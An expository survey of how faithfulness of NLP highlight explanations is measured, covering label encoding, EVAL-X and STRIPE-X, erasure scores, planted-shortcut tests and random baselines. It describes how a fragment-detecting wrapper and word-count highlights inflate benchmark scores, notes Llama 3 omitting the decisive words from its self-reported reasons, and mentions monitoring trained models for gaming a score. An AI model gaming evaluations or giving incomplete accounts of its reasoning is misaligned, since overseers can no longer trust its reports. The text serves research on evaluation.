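The pixel L2X selects is almost useless for predicting the label without the code. In a test of recognizing an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four explainers in that test from best to worst, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

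If EVAL-X's evaluator is perfect and the labels are the classifier's own predictions, the probability it gives to the classifier's prediction equals the highlight's local sufficiency, provided that the highlight includes each token's position. Computing sufficiency directly requires other texts in the sample with the same tokens. The evaluator doesn't need these matches because it can generalize to highlights absent from its training data, but the result then depends on how well it has learned.

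Very short highlights are difficult for EVAL-X. If each token of a 20-word review is kept with probability 1/2, only one in about 52,000 selections leaves a single word, so the training data contains almost no one-word highlights. For a 784-pixel image, a lone pixel would practically never appear in training. A low score could then reflect an unfamiliar input rather than an uninformative highlight, although a single background pixel clearly can't identify a digit. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each selection and got similar results. An explainer can also defeat EVAL-X by optimizing for its score, as the next section shows.

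### A definition of encoding

The comma code is an obvious case of encoding, but a highlight can also contain real evidence and still reveal more about the label than its words do. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding to cover both cases. An explanation encodes if, for some of its highlights, knowing that the explainer chose those tokens gives information about the label beyond what the tokens themselves give.

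This is the difference between what consistency and sufficiency measure. For a given highlight, let p be the share of positive predictions among the texts that receive it, and r the share among all the texts to which it applies. The explanation encodes if p and r differ. For the texts that receive the highlight, average consistency is p² + (1 − p)² and average sufficiency is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Subtracting gives

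consistency − sufficiency = (2p − 1)(p − r)

For the comma, p is 0 and r is about 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If p equals r for every highlight, the two scores are the same, so a gap between the true scores always means that the explanation encodes the label. An explanation can also encode the label without producing a gap, because the gap is zero when p is 0.5, and positive and negative gaps can cancel out in the average.

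Encoding is a matter of degree, and some of it is harmless. In the six short reviews used earlier, the key-word highlighter had a consistency of 1 for "great" but a sufficiency of 2/3, because it marked "not" rather than "great" in "not a great film". Marking "great" therefore also signals that the review doesn't contain "not". A reader would still learn something true about the classifier. An explanation that doesn't encode can also be useless. Puli and colleagues note that a method that always selects the same positions, as First Word does, never encodes.

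Puli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. In position-based encoding, the position of the marked token reveals the class, as in the first-word and last-word code. In prediction-based encoding, the explainer marks a word that usually occurs with the class but isn't the reason for it. For example, in the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," marking "terrible" makes a negative prediction look well supported, although the word describes the day. In marginal encoding, the explainer marks a real reason but leaves out the words that made it relevant.

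Researchers found marginal encoding in Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Each review contained "My day was" and "the movie was", each followed by an adjective, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The researchers asked the model to identify the sentiment about the movie and list all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the closing sentence, which determined which of the two adjectives applied to the movie.

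For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", the model listed "hollow" with the first ending and "resplendent" with the second. If its predictions are correct, such highlights have a consistency of 1. Their sufficiency would be about 0.75 if both endings are equally common and the adjectives are chosen independently, because "hollow" decides the label in only half of the reviews that call the movie "hollow". In the other half, the other adjective decides the label, which is negative half the time.

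EVAL-X doesn't always penalize highlights that encode the label. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label, but a limit on explanation length can make that score unattainable. They tested this on images made of four patches. The color of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, "dog" or "cat", so the best explanation marks the color and the relevant animal. The scores below are average log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better, and guessing scores −0.69.

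| Explanation | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and relevant animal | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Relevant animal only | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position code | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Puli and colleagues' own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the extra information about the label in the choice of tokens. If the penalty is multiplied by a large enough number, any explanation that doesn't encode the label scores higher than any that does. With the multiplier of 20 used in these tests, Llama 3's highlights scored −2.78, far below the −0.69 for guessing.

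Because of that guarantee, STRIPE-X ranks the explanation that always marks the bottom right patch above the one that always marks the relevant animal. The bottom-right explanation ignores the image, and half the time it marks an animal that had nothing to do with the label. EVAL-X reverses this ranking, which seems better for someone who wants to know what determined the label. STRIPE-X is more useful as a test for encoding than as an overall ranking of explanations.

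### Repairs

A selector that uses a code leaves the real evidence outside the highlight. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the hidden words, and trained the selector to make this difficult. They also tested a selector that receives a predicted label as an extra input, which makes a code easier to learn. The table shows how accurately a model could predict the label from the highlight and from the remaining words. The first task uses sentences about the appearance of beers, with highlights of about eight words. The second task is to classify the relation between two things named in a sentence into one of 19 classes, with highlights of about six words.

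| Selector | Beer, highlight | Beer, rest | Relations, highlight | Relations, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Standard, third network | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Given the label | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Given the label, third network | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |

On the beer reviews, the selector that received the label had almost the same accuracy as a model with the full text (87.1%). But the words it left out were nearly as informative, giving 85.8% accuracy. Removing eight random words lowered accuracy more than removing its highlights did, so the highlights contained less evidence than random words, and the selector's accuracy must have come largely from a code for the label. The third network lowered accuracy on the remaining words to 73.6%, but it also lowered the selector's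 accuracy by 1.7 points.

Testing the words left after the highlighted ones are removed doesn't detect marginal encoding. In the animal images, removing the relevant animal leaves the color and an irrelevant animal, which carry no information about the label. The ROAR measure removes the highlighted parts and trains a new model on the rest. Puli and colleagues found that it gave this explanation the same score as the best explanation (0.69).

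To discourage highlights that encode the label, Chang and colleagues train two selectors for each class. One marks evidence in texts that belong to the class, and the other is trained to produce highlights that look the same from texts that don't. A third network is trained to tell the two apart. A comma is easy to imitate because both kinds of text contain commas, so marking commas doesn't help the first selector. "Great" is harder to imitate because fewer negative reviews contain it. The method therefore favors words whose presence is evidence for the class, which sufficiency also rewards. Their proof that the method avoids codes assumes that words occur independently within each class. With short highlights of beer reviews, its F1 was higher than the standard model's for appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much lower for aroma (40.1 against 57.3).

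*FR* uses a simpler repair, in which the selector and the predictor share the same encoder, the part of the network that turns tokens into numerical representations. The encoder has to learn which tokens are uninformative so that the selector can choose good words. Liu and colleagues prove that an ideal shared encoder represents all uninformative tokens alike, so the predictor can't tell a comma from a full stop. Real networks only approximate this, and the strongest planted code still lowered the repaired model's F1 from 67.0 to 51.0.

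Liu and colleagues (2025) add an attacker, a second selector that looks for tokens that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop in a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50/50 answer on the attacker's selections. Attacks on standard models succeeded very often, which is more direct evidence that predictors learn meaningless signals than the experiment with random fragments. The extra training reduced the success rate to about 50%.

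An attacker could also mark real praise in a mixed review with a negative label, which would teach the predictor to distrust informative words. Liu and colleagues show that this effect is limited. If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, the predictor should still assign "positive" a probability of at least 0.75 when it sees praise. When highlights covered about 10% of the words, the attacker raised F1 for appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 in the standard model and from 50.8 to 57.7 in the model with a shared encoder. Some other gains were small, such as the rise from 58.8 to 59.7 for palate with highlights of about 20%.

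REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code because it trains the predictor on random selections. In three synthetic tasks where one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained explainers did so 24% to 62% of the time. But Puli and colleagues found that a strict length limit brings marginal encoding back. When they allowed REAL-X only one patch of each animal image, it marked the relevant animal and left out the color every time.

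## Raising the scores without changing the highlights

Erasure scores depend on a model's confidence when it is given fragments of a text, which people rarely submit in ordinary use. A developer could therefore raise the scores by changing only how the model responds to fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised scores this way on five of ERASER's datasets. They also used word counts to build highlights that passed EVAL-X, the test meant to expose label codes.

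### Four explainers on film reviews

Hsia and colleagues trained the transformer BERT on ERASER's film reviews and highlighted 10% of the tokens in each review. They compared attention, LIME, random selection and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token as the input changes gradually from blank to the actual text. They reversed the sign of erasure sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores in the table. The last three columns show the scores after they modified the model.

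| Highlights | Erasure suff. | Comp. | Sum | Modified, erasure suff. | Modified, comp. | Modified, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| LIME | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Random | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The table's row for random highlights is probably a copying error, because all six numbers match the random row for BoolQ. In that row, random highlights beat attention and Integrated Gradients on erasure sufficiency and are worse only on comprehensiveness. This conflicts with a chart in the paper, which gives the unmodified model's average confidence as 64.8% on random words alone, 88.6% on attention's words and 91% on Integrated Gradients' words. The other three rows imply a confidence of about 99% on whole reviews, so random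 highlights should score about −0.35 on erasure sufficiency and 0.05 on comprehensiveness, which is last on both. That would fit the original ERASER results, in which random tokens did far worse than any explainer on film reviews.

### A model that recognizes fragments

The modification is a wrapper, a layer of software that checks each input before the classifier's answer goes out. Its main part is a detector, a second BERT model. Hsia and colleagues trained it on three versions of every training text: the whole text, the highlighted words alone, and the remaining words. The detector learns to tell these apart and, for fragments, to work out which label the classifier had predicted for the whole text. The wrapper then does one of three things:

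1. If the input is a whole text, it returns the classifier's own answer.
2. If the input is the highlight from a text classified as positive, it returns "positive" with a confidence of 100%.
3. If the input is what remains of such a text, it returns "positive" with a confidence of 0%.

Negative texts get the same treatment with the labels swapped. The film classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, while the comprehensiveness of attention's highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Hsia and colleagues report that the detector recognized 99% of whole texts across datasets and explainers, so predictions and highlights rarely changed. The few errors lowered F1 slightly on some datasets, such as FEVER, where it fell from 90.7 to 89.2 with gradient highlights. LIME's highlights are more likely to change than attention's, because LIME runs the model on shortened copies of the text and the detector could mistake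 some of them for fragments.

The detector can lower the confidence on the remaining words only by inferring the predicted label from them. The high comprehensiveness score therefore depends on evidence that the highlight left out. A highlight that contained all the evidence should be harder to exploit this way.

### Why the two scores can't add up to more than 1

Let c be the model's confidence in its prediction for the whole text, a its confidence in the same class given only the highlight, and b its confidence given only the rest. With the sign of erasure sufficiency reversed,

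erasure sufficiency + comprehensiveness = (a − c) + (c − b) = a − b

The two scores add up to a − b, because the confidence on the whole text cancels out. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the sum is at most 1. In the paper's example, a model classifies "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with a confidence of 0.7. Its confidence is 0.8 on the highlighted words and 0.4 on the rest, so the scores are 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A perfect wrapper changes 0.8 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, which raises the scores to 0.3 and 0.7.

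A perfect wrapper always scores 1 − c on erasure sufficiency and c on comprehensiveness. The film classifier's c is about 0.99, so almost all of the possible gain is in comprehensiveness. Hsia and colleagues report an average gain of 0.05 in erasure sufficiency on the films, but it falls below 0.01 without the doubtful random row.

The sums in the table fall short of 1 because the detector makes mistakes. If it recognizes every whole text and errs only by giving fragments the wrong label, each mistake lowers that text's sum by 1. Each text supplies three inputs, the whole text and two fragments, so the average sum should be 1 minus three times the detector's error rate. For attention on the films, the detector was 93.3% accurate, which gives 0.80, as in the table. The formula comes within 0.01 of the published sum in seven of the eight cases on films and BoolQ. The exception is random highlights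 on the films, where the detector's accuracy of 85.0% gives 0.55, but the published sum is 0.77.

This correction doesn't affect the paper's most worrying result, which is that random highlights on a wrapped model score better than any explainer's highlights on the original model. A sum of 0.55 is still well above LIME's 0.37. On MultiRC, a set of reading comprehension questions, random highlights on the wrapped model had a sum of 0.47, while the best explainer on the original model had 0.11.

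### Word counts that pass EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues tried to pass EVAL-X, a test in which a separate evaluator predicts the label from the highlight. Their highlights used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. For each word, they divided its frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in reviews with the other label, then highlighted the words in the review with the highest ratios. A review classified as positive might have "superb" and "touching" highlighted whether or not the classifier relied on them.

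| Words highlighted | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |

The classifier was 92.5% accurate. Hsia and colleagues counted a highlighter as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% lower than that, so theirs was caught with one or five words but not with ten. The margin at ten words is thin, since accuracy varied by about 5 points between evaluators trained from different random starting points. With 100 words, EVAL-X was almost as accurate as the classifier.

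A second method searches for words that make the evaluator predict the desired label. One well-chosen word can be enough when the evaluator is accessible. Anyone with the training data can also build a similar evaluator, so Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations and combined their votes to choose words without access to the original. A single word chosen this way gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for the model's own predictions, although longer highlights did not always do as well.

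### The same highlights under consistency and sufficiency

Consistency and sufficiency use only predictions for whole texts, so a wrapper that leaves those predictions unchanged can't raise either score. Highlights built from word counts can still get a high consistency score. In the EVAL-X experiment, someone who knows the word ratios could recover the classifier's prediction from every highlight, even those with one word. When the best possible guesser makes no errors, the Gibbs decoder makes none either, so consistency on those reviews is 1.

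One-word highlights of this kind also have high sufficiency. If the classes are balanced and a word occurs in r times as many positive reviews as negative ones, r/(1 + r) of the reviews containing it are positive. If the classifier's predictions also mostly match the labels, a word that is four times as common in positive reviews has a sufficiency of about 0.8. Picking the word with the highest ratio then amounts to picking the one with the highest sufficiency.

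On the six short reviews used earlier, with the predictions as labels, the method marks the same words as the rarest-word highlighter, except that it can choose "dull" instead of "plot" in the fifth review. With either word, it scores 1 for consistency and 0.94 for sufficiency, the same as that highlighter. The comma code also had perfect consistency, but its sufficiency was near chance.

In a sample, the scores would be much lower. With "dull", the estimates for the six reviews are 0.33 for consistency and 0.42 for sufficiency, because several of the marked words occur only once. The problem would be worse in real data, since the highest ratios often belong to rare words that happen to occur in only one class. A set of ten such words would almost never repeat, so the consistency estimate would be close to zero. These low estimates are not a reliable safeguard, because a highlighter that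 picked one word from a short list of common, typical words would repeat its highlights often and could get high estimates on both measures.

A reader can still learn from these highlights that, for example, the classifier usually labels reviews containing "superb" as positive. But the highlights can't show that "superb" was the reason for the label on a particular review. Two classifiers that assign the same label to a review would get the same highlight, even if one relied on "superb" and the other on a rating at the end. Neither consistency nor sufficiency can distinguish these classifiers if they make the same predictions on every text.

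### What the inflated scores mean

The wrapped model's high comprehensiveness score is accurate, because its confidence drops sharply when the highlighted words are missing. Hsia and colleagues object that nobody wants an explanation of that behavior, and the wrapper has not changed how the model classifies whole reviews.

They conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. In their view, optimizing a benchmark is legitimate, and optimizing a good one leads to useful progress. Reducing errors on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, required advances in computer vision, while the wrapper improved the scores without improving any explanation. They don't rule out better measures. DeYoung and colleagues had themselves called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and hoped that ERASER would lead to further research.

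The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes this wording to Strathern, who generalized an observation by Goodhart about monetary policy. According to the essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, Goodhart himself made a narrower claim, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The narrower version fits this case better. If nobody has tuned a model for the test, a fall in confidence after deleting a word may be a reasonable sign that the model relied on that word, but this connection disappears when someone designs the model's responses to deletion.

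The result therefore most undermines comparisons between models and scores that a company reports about a model it won't let others inspect. It matters less to an auditor who compares several explainers on one ordinary model, although the out-of-distribution objection still applies. Scoring random highlights on the same wrapped model might expose the trick, because each detector learns to recognize one explainer's fragments. Hsia and colleagues trained a new detector for each explainer, so their experiment doesn't show whether this check would work.

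Developers can also change a model's response to fragments unintentionally. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses explanations to guide the training of classifiers, then reports both erasure scores as evidence of how well the explanations reflect the decision process. It divides the fall in confidence by the original confidence, but a wrapper could still get a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. The version in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which counts changed predictions, has the same weakness.

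### Optimizing the highlights instead

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, published a year before the wrapper study, Zhou and Shah (2022) kept the model fixed and optimized the highlights. They argue that people who accept the erasure scores as the definition of a good explanation should search for the explanation with the best score instead of using LIME or SHAP. Their method ranks words from most to least important, adding one word at a time and keeping the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far.

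On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search reached a sum of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for random rankings. It took slightly less time than LIME. Zhou and Shah then tested whether the search had merely exploited the two scores. They used a different measure, the share of words that must be deleted to change the prediction, which was 25.2% for the search, 28.1% for LIME and 72.3% for random rankings. When they added random noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell a little faster than the others' on some measures, but the search still did best overall. They found at most slight overfitting to the model.

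This is reassuring for anyone choosing highlights for a model that nobody has tampered with. However, those checks also measure how the model responds to deleted words, so they could share the same flaw. Zhou and Shah favor testing whether explanations make a measurable difference in practical work, such as finding errors in a model. But an explanation can be useful in that sense without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of misleading punctuation highlights showed.

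### The reply on EVAL-X and later safeguards

Puli and colleagues answered the EVAL-X result directly by proving that an explanation with the best possible score can't encode the label. The two findings are compatible because they use different scores. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on which class is more likely. Puli and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability given to the label, which also depends on having the right degree of confidence. If the whole review makes "positive" 95% likely but the highlighted words alone make it only 60% likely, both lead to the same guess and so the same accuracy, but the average log score is −0.20 for the whole review and −0.53 for the highlighted words.

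The proof also assumes a perfect evaluator, but searching for words that sway a particular evaluator can exploit that evaluator's mistakes. The proof covers only the best possible score. One method in the animal-image test, similar to the word-count highlights, marks the single patch that best supports the predicted label. EVAL-X ranked this method above always marking the same patch, while STRIPE-X gave it −1.30, which is worse than guessing.

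Later researchers have proposed changes to the test inputs and to the scores. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) presents the soft erasure scores as a way to keep the inputs closer to real ones, but a detector could probably still recognize partly blanked words. For explanations written in sentences, Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC, which counts both the influential words that an explanation mentions and the irrelevant ones. An explanation that repeats the whole input mentions every influential word but also every irrelevant one, so it scores 0.5, the same as chance.

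*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats the score as a target and monitors the model for signs of gaming it. It tracks whether explanations become suspiciously short, which would reduce the risk of naming an irrelevant word, and how many of their words come straight from the prompt. It also tests the trained models on two datasets not used in training.

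## Tests in which the right highlight is known in advance

Erasure scores and EVAL-X are based on how a model responds to a highlight, and for an ordinary model nobody can check the result against a known correct highlight. Researchers can instead train a model on data built so that certain tokens decide the label, and check whether an explainer marks those tokens. They can also train it on data in which no token helps predict the label, and check whether the explainer still favors some tokens.

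### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, hid artificial clues in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random places, and let those tokens alone set the label. The copies made each training set 20% larger. There were three kinds of clue:

- **Single token:** one made-up token means class 0 and another means class 1.
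- **Token in context:** the same two tokens count only if a third one is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens occur, and whichever comes first sets the label.

For the last two kinds, they also inserted single clue tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

They then checked that the models used the clues. Models trained on the mixed data classified over 99.9% of the planted texts correctly on average. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, so nothing else in the planted texts predicted the label. The table shows precision on SST-2, which is the share of an explainer's top tokens (one or two, depending on the size of the clue) that are clue tokens.

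| Explainer | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient has hundreds of numbers per token, and the first two rows differ only in how they reduce these to one score. Averaging lets positive and negative numbers cancel, which probably explains why it does so much worse than taking the vector's length.

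A method that works well on one model or type of clue can do poorly on another. Gradient length is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM its precision on two-token clues is about 0.5, the score it would get by always finding exactly one of the two tokens. Gradient times input finds all the single-token clues in the LSTM, but its precision falls to 0.35 on the longer IMDB reviews when the clue depends on context.

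The ordered pair also shows that consistency can be higher for an incomplete highlight than for the right one. The right highlight contains both clue tokens, so it is the same for every planted text, whatever the label. If the highlight doesn't record word order, its consistency and sufficiency on balanced planted texts are both 0.5, the chance level. A highlighter that marks only the earlier clue token has a consistency of 1, because that token determines the label. Its sufficiency is still 0.5, as with the comma code.

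Sarpong and Commey recommend planted shortcuts because researchers then know what the model relied on, which human-marked evidence cannot tell them. But a made-up token that always decides the label is much easier to find than most natural evidence. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, object that such clues are extreme cases, and use actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occurred in only 0.3% of the training reviews, but putting the "negative" actor's name in place of the original one in positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. Putting the "positive" actor's name in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

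Because the name doesn't decide every case, an explainer shouldn't always rank it first. Eshuijs and colleagues instead tested whether explainers scored it higher than a neutral name in the same review. LIME and their own method both separated the two kinds of name better than Integrated Gradients did. Their method traces the output of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Switching off the heads it identified cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which is separate evidence that those heads carried the effect. They warn that their method could still mislead when a model uses the whole sentence properly, because the model may collect information from earlier words at the final full stop, which the method would then mark.

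### Models with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used data with no clues to the label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third contained different punctuation marks in random order. Each had 8,000 training sequences and 1,000 test sequences. As expected, the models did no better than guessing.

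Kamp and colleagues recorded the top-ranked token for each test sequence, using ten versions of each model trained from different random starting points. If neither the model nor the explainer is biased toward certain positions, these tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between the observed spread and an even one, which is 0 when the two match and can't exceed 1.

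| Explainer | Words and full stops, BERT | Words and full stops, ModernBERT | Full stops and commas, BERT | Full stops and commas, ModernBERT | Mixed punctuation, BERT | Mixed punctuation, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
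| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

If one position got 16% of the top tokens instead of 5%, and the others shared the rest equally, the distance would be about 0.16. A distance of 0.66 would require about 76% in one position, so the distances can't be read as shares of highlights. The gradient reached 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it strongly favored the start of the text and so behaved much like the First Word highlighter. Explanations of BERT mostly favored the end.

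Some explainers were also biased toward certain tokens. For ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients marked full stops more often than commas, with a distance of 0.10, and the gradient method had a distance of 0.56 on mixed punctuation. Averaged over the explainers, position bias was weaker for ModernBERT than for BERT on two datasets and equal on the third, but token bias was stronger on all three.

Random labels ensure that position is unrelated to the class, but the model may still use position. A network trained on noise still gives different outputs for different sequences, and those outputs could depend most on the first token, in which case the gradient would correctly highlight it. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distances reflect the model's biases as well as the explainer's.

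To separate them, they compared the six explainers on the same models. The gradient was furthest from the other explainers on position in five of six cases. In all six, the explainer furthest from the others was also furthest from an even spread. This is partly automatic, because when most explainers are close to even, any explainer far from even is also far from them. The comparison shows that the choice of explainer matters, but it doesn't prove that the outlier is wrong.

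Neither erasure score distinguished the gradient from the other explainers. On mixed punctuation, comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for every explainer, and erasure sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. The gradient scored 0.00 on both, and its erasure sufficiency would look excellent on its own. (The paper's text swaps the definitions of the two scores, but its formulas are the standard ones.)

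The near-zero scores may partly result from how they are calculated. Kamp and colleagues describe them as changes in the probability of the true label. If keeping only the highlight lowers the probability of one class by 0.2, it raises that of the other by 0.2. With random labels, these changes cancel out on average, regardless of the highlight's quality. SHAP's −0.07 on ModernBERT seems large for this explanation, so Kamp and colleagues may have used the predicted class instead. Even then, a model that has learned nothing may have low confidence to begin with, so its confidence can't fall much. They suggest using near-zero scores as a sign that the model found no pattern in the data, which is a more modest use than ranking explainers.

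They also tested BERT and ModernBERT models that had learned to recognize texts about causes and effects, with F1 above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six possible orders. If the same sentence dominated in every order, the top tokens would be spread evenly over first, middle and last place. For BERT, they were in the last sentence slightly more often, especially in non-causal texts. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with SHAP and 0.01 with LIME. Here too, the model itself might give more weight to later sentences.

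Gradients did very well for BERT in the planted-shortcut test but had the strongest position bias here. Both results can hold because a decisive clue can outweigh a bias that appears when the evidence is weak. In an ordinary review, where the evidence is spread over many words, an explainer that finds planted tokens may therefore still highlight tokens because of their position.

### Real highlights against random ones

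*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* tested the scores instead of the explainers. For each of three datasets and two models, it paired 8,000 real explanations with random ones for the same texts and counted how often a score rated the real one as more faithful. For BERT, comprehensiveness did so 76.7% of the time and erasure sufficiency 73.6%. A score that checks only whether deleting the top word changes the prediction did so 8.1% of the time. Most of its failures were ties, because deleting one word rarely changes a prediction.

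The test assumes that the real explanation is more faithful than the random one. The study proves that its estimate is off by less than ε, an upper bound on how often this assumption is wrong, but nobody knows ε for these explainers. If the random explanation were actually better in 23.3% of pairs, a perfect faithfulness score would favor the real one in only 76.7%. The averaged gradient, one of the explainers the study treated as faithful, found BERT's single planted token in only 41% of SST-2 texts. Random choice would do far worse, finding it about 5% of the time in a 20-token text. The assumption is therefore reasonable on average but doubtful for individual texts.

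The test is also somewhat circular, because another of the explainers deletes each word in turn and measures the fall in confidence, which is almost the same calculation as comprehensiveness. And because the alternative is always random, the test doesn't show whether a score would rule out a highlight optimized for it.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* later used the same comparison to support its soft erasure scores. Zaman and Srivastava used edited facts for written explanations, and these give a firmer basis for judging which explanation is right.

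### Comparing equal numbers of words

A random baseline is fair only if it highlights as much text as the explainer does. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases as explanations for sentence-pair and fact-checking tasks. All three types marked the same number of tokens in each text. The baselines were random tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs, but they matched the average number over the dataset, not the number in each text. Sun's 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the study.

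They generated every type of explanation with three methods for each of two models on each of two datasets, which gave 12 comparisons. Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of them and token pairs in five. Phrase pairs had the best erasure sufficiency in seven. But on FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, phrase pairs and token pairs did not clearly beat their random baselines on erasure sufficiency. Some of the advantage of phrases may therefore come from giving the model connected text, regardless of which phrases the explainer selects.

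The random baseline also changes how to interpret agreement with human-marked evidence. For BERT on FEVER, single tokens chosen by the three methods had an average precision of 57% to 61%, compared with 63% for random tokens.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar problem with soft erasure scores. The version they examined keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so an explainer that scores every word highly keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. The best established explainer got 0.089, and only Huang and Chan's new method beat random scores, with 0.138.

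Their correction raises every importance score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the importance of word i. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results by the area under the curve. Random scores then had the worst average soft sufficiency for both language models they tested, as one would hope.

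Soft comprehensiveness remained unreliable. On SST-2, random scores beat all eight explainers for one model and came second for the other. Most explainers beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need that much context or because the explainers rank the most important words badly.

### Known answers without planted tokens

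Some tests take the known answer from ordinary language or from a model's existing behavior, which avoids training a special model. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", so "keys" should be highlighted. This is the right highlight only if the model follows the grammar rather than some other pattern.

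Another chapter of Sun's thesis uses documents that contradict what a language model has memorized. If the model normally answers "Havana" but answers "Accra" after reading a document that names Accra, the answer must have come from the document. With two contradictory documents, the answer shows which one the model used. In either case, it doesn't show every word in the document that influenced the model. The chapter tests four highlighting methods on five language models. All four strongly favored certain positions when there were several documents, and they became less accurate as the text grew longer. Gradient-based methods, which had worked so well for finding planted tokens in BERT, were of little use.

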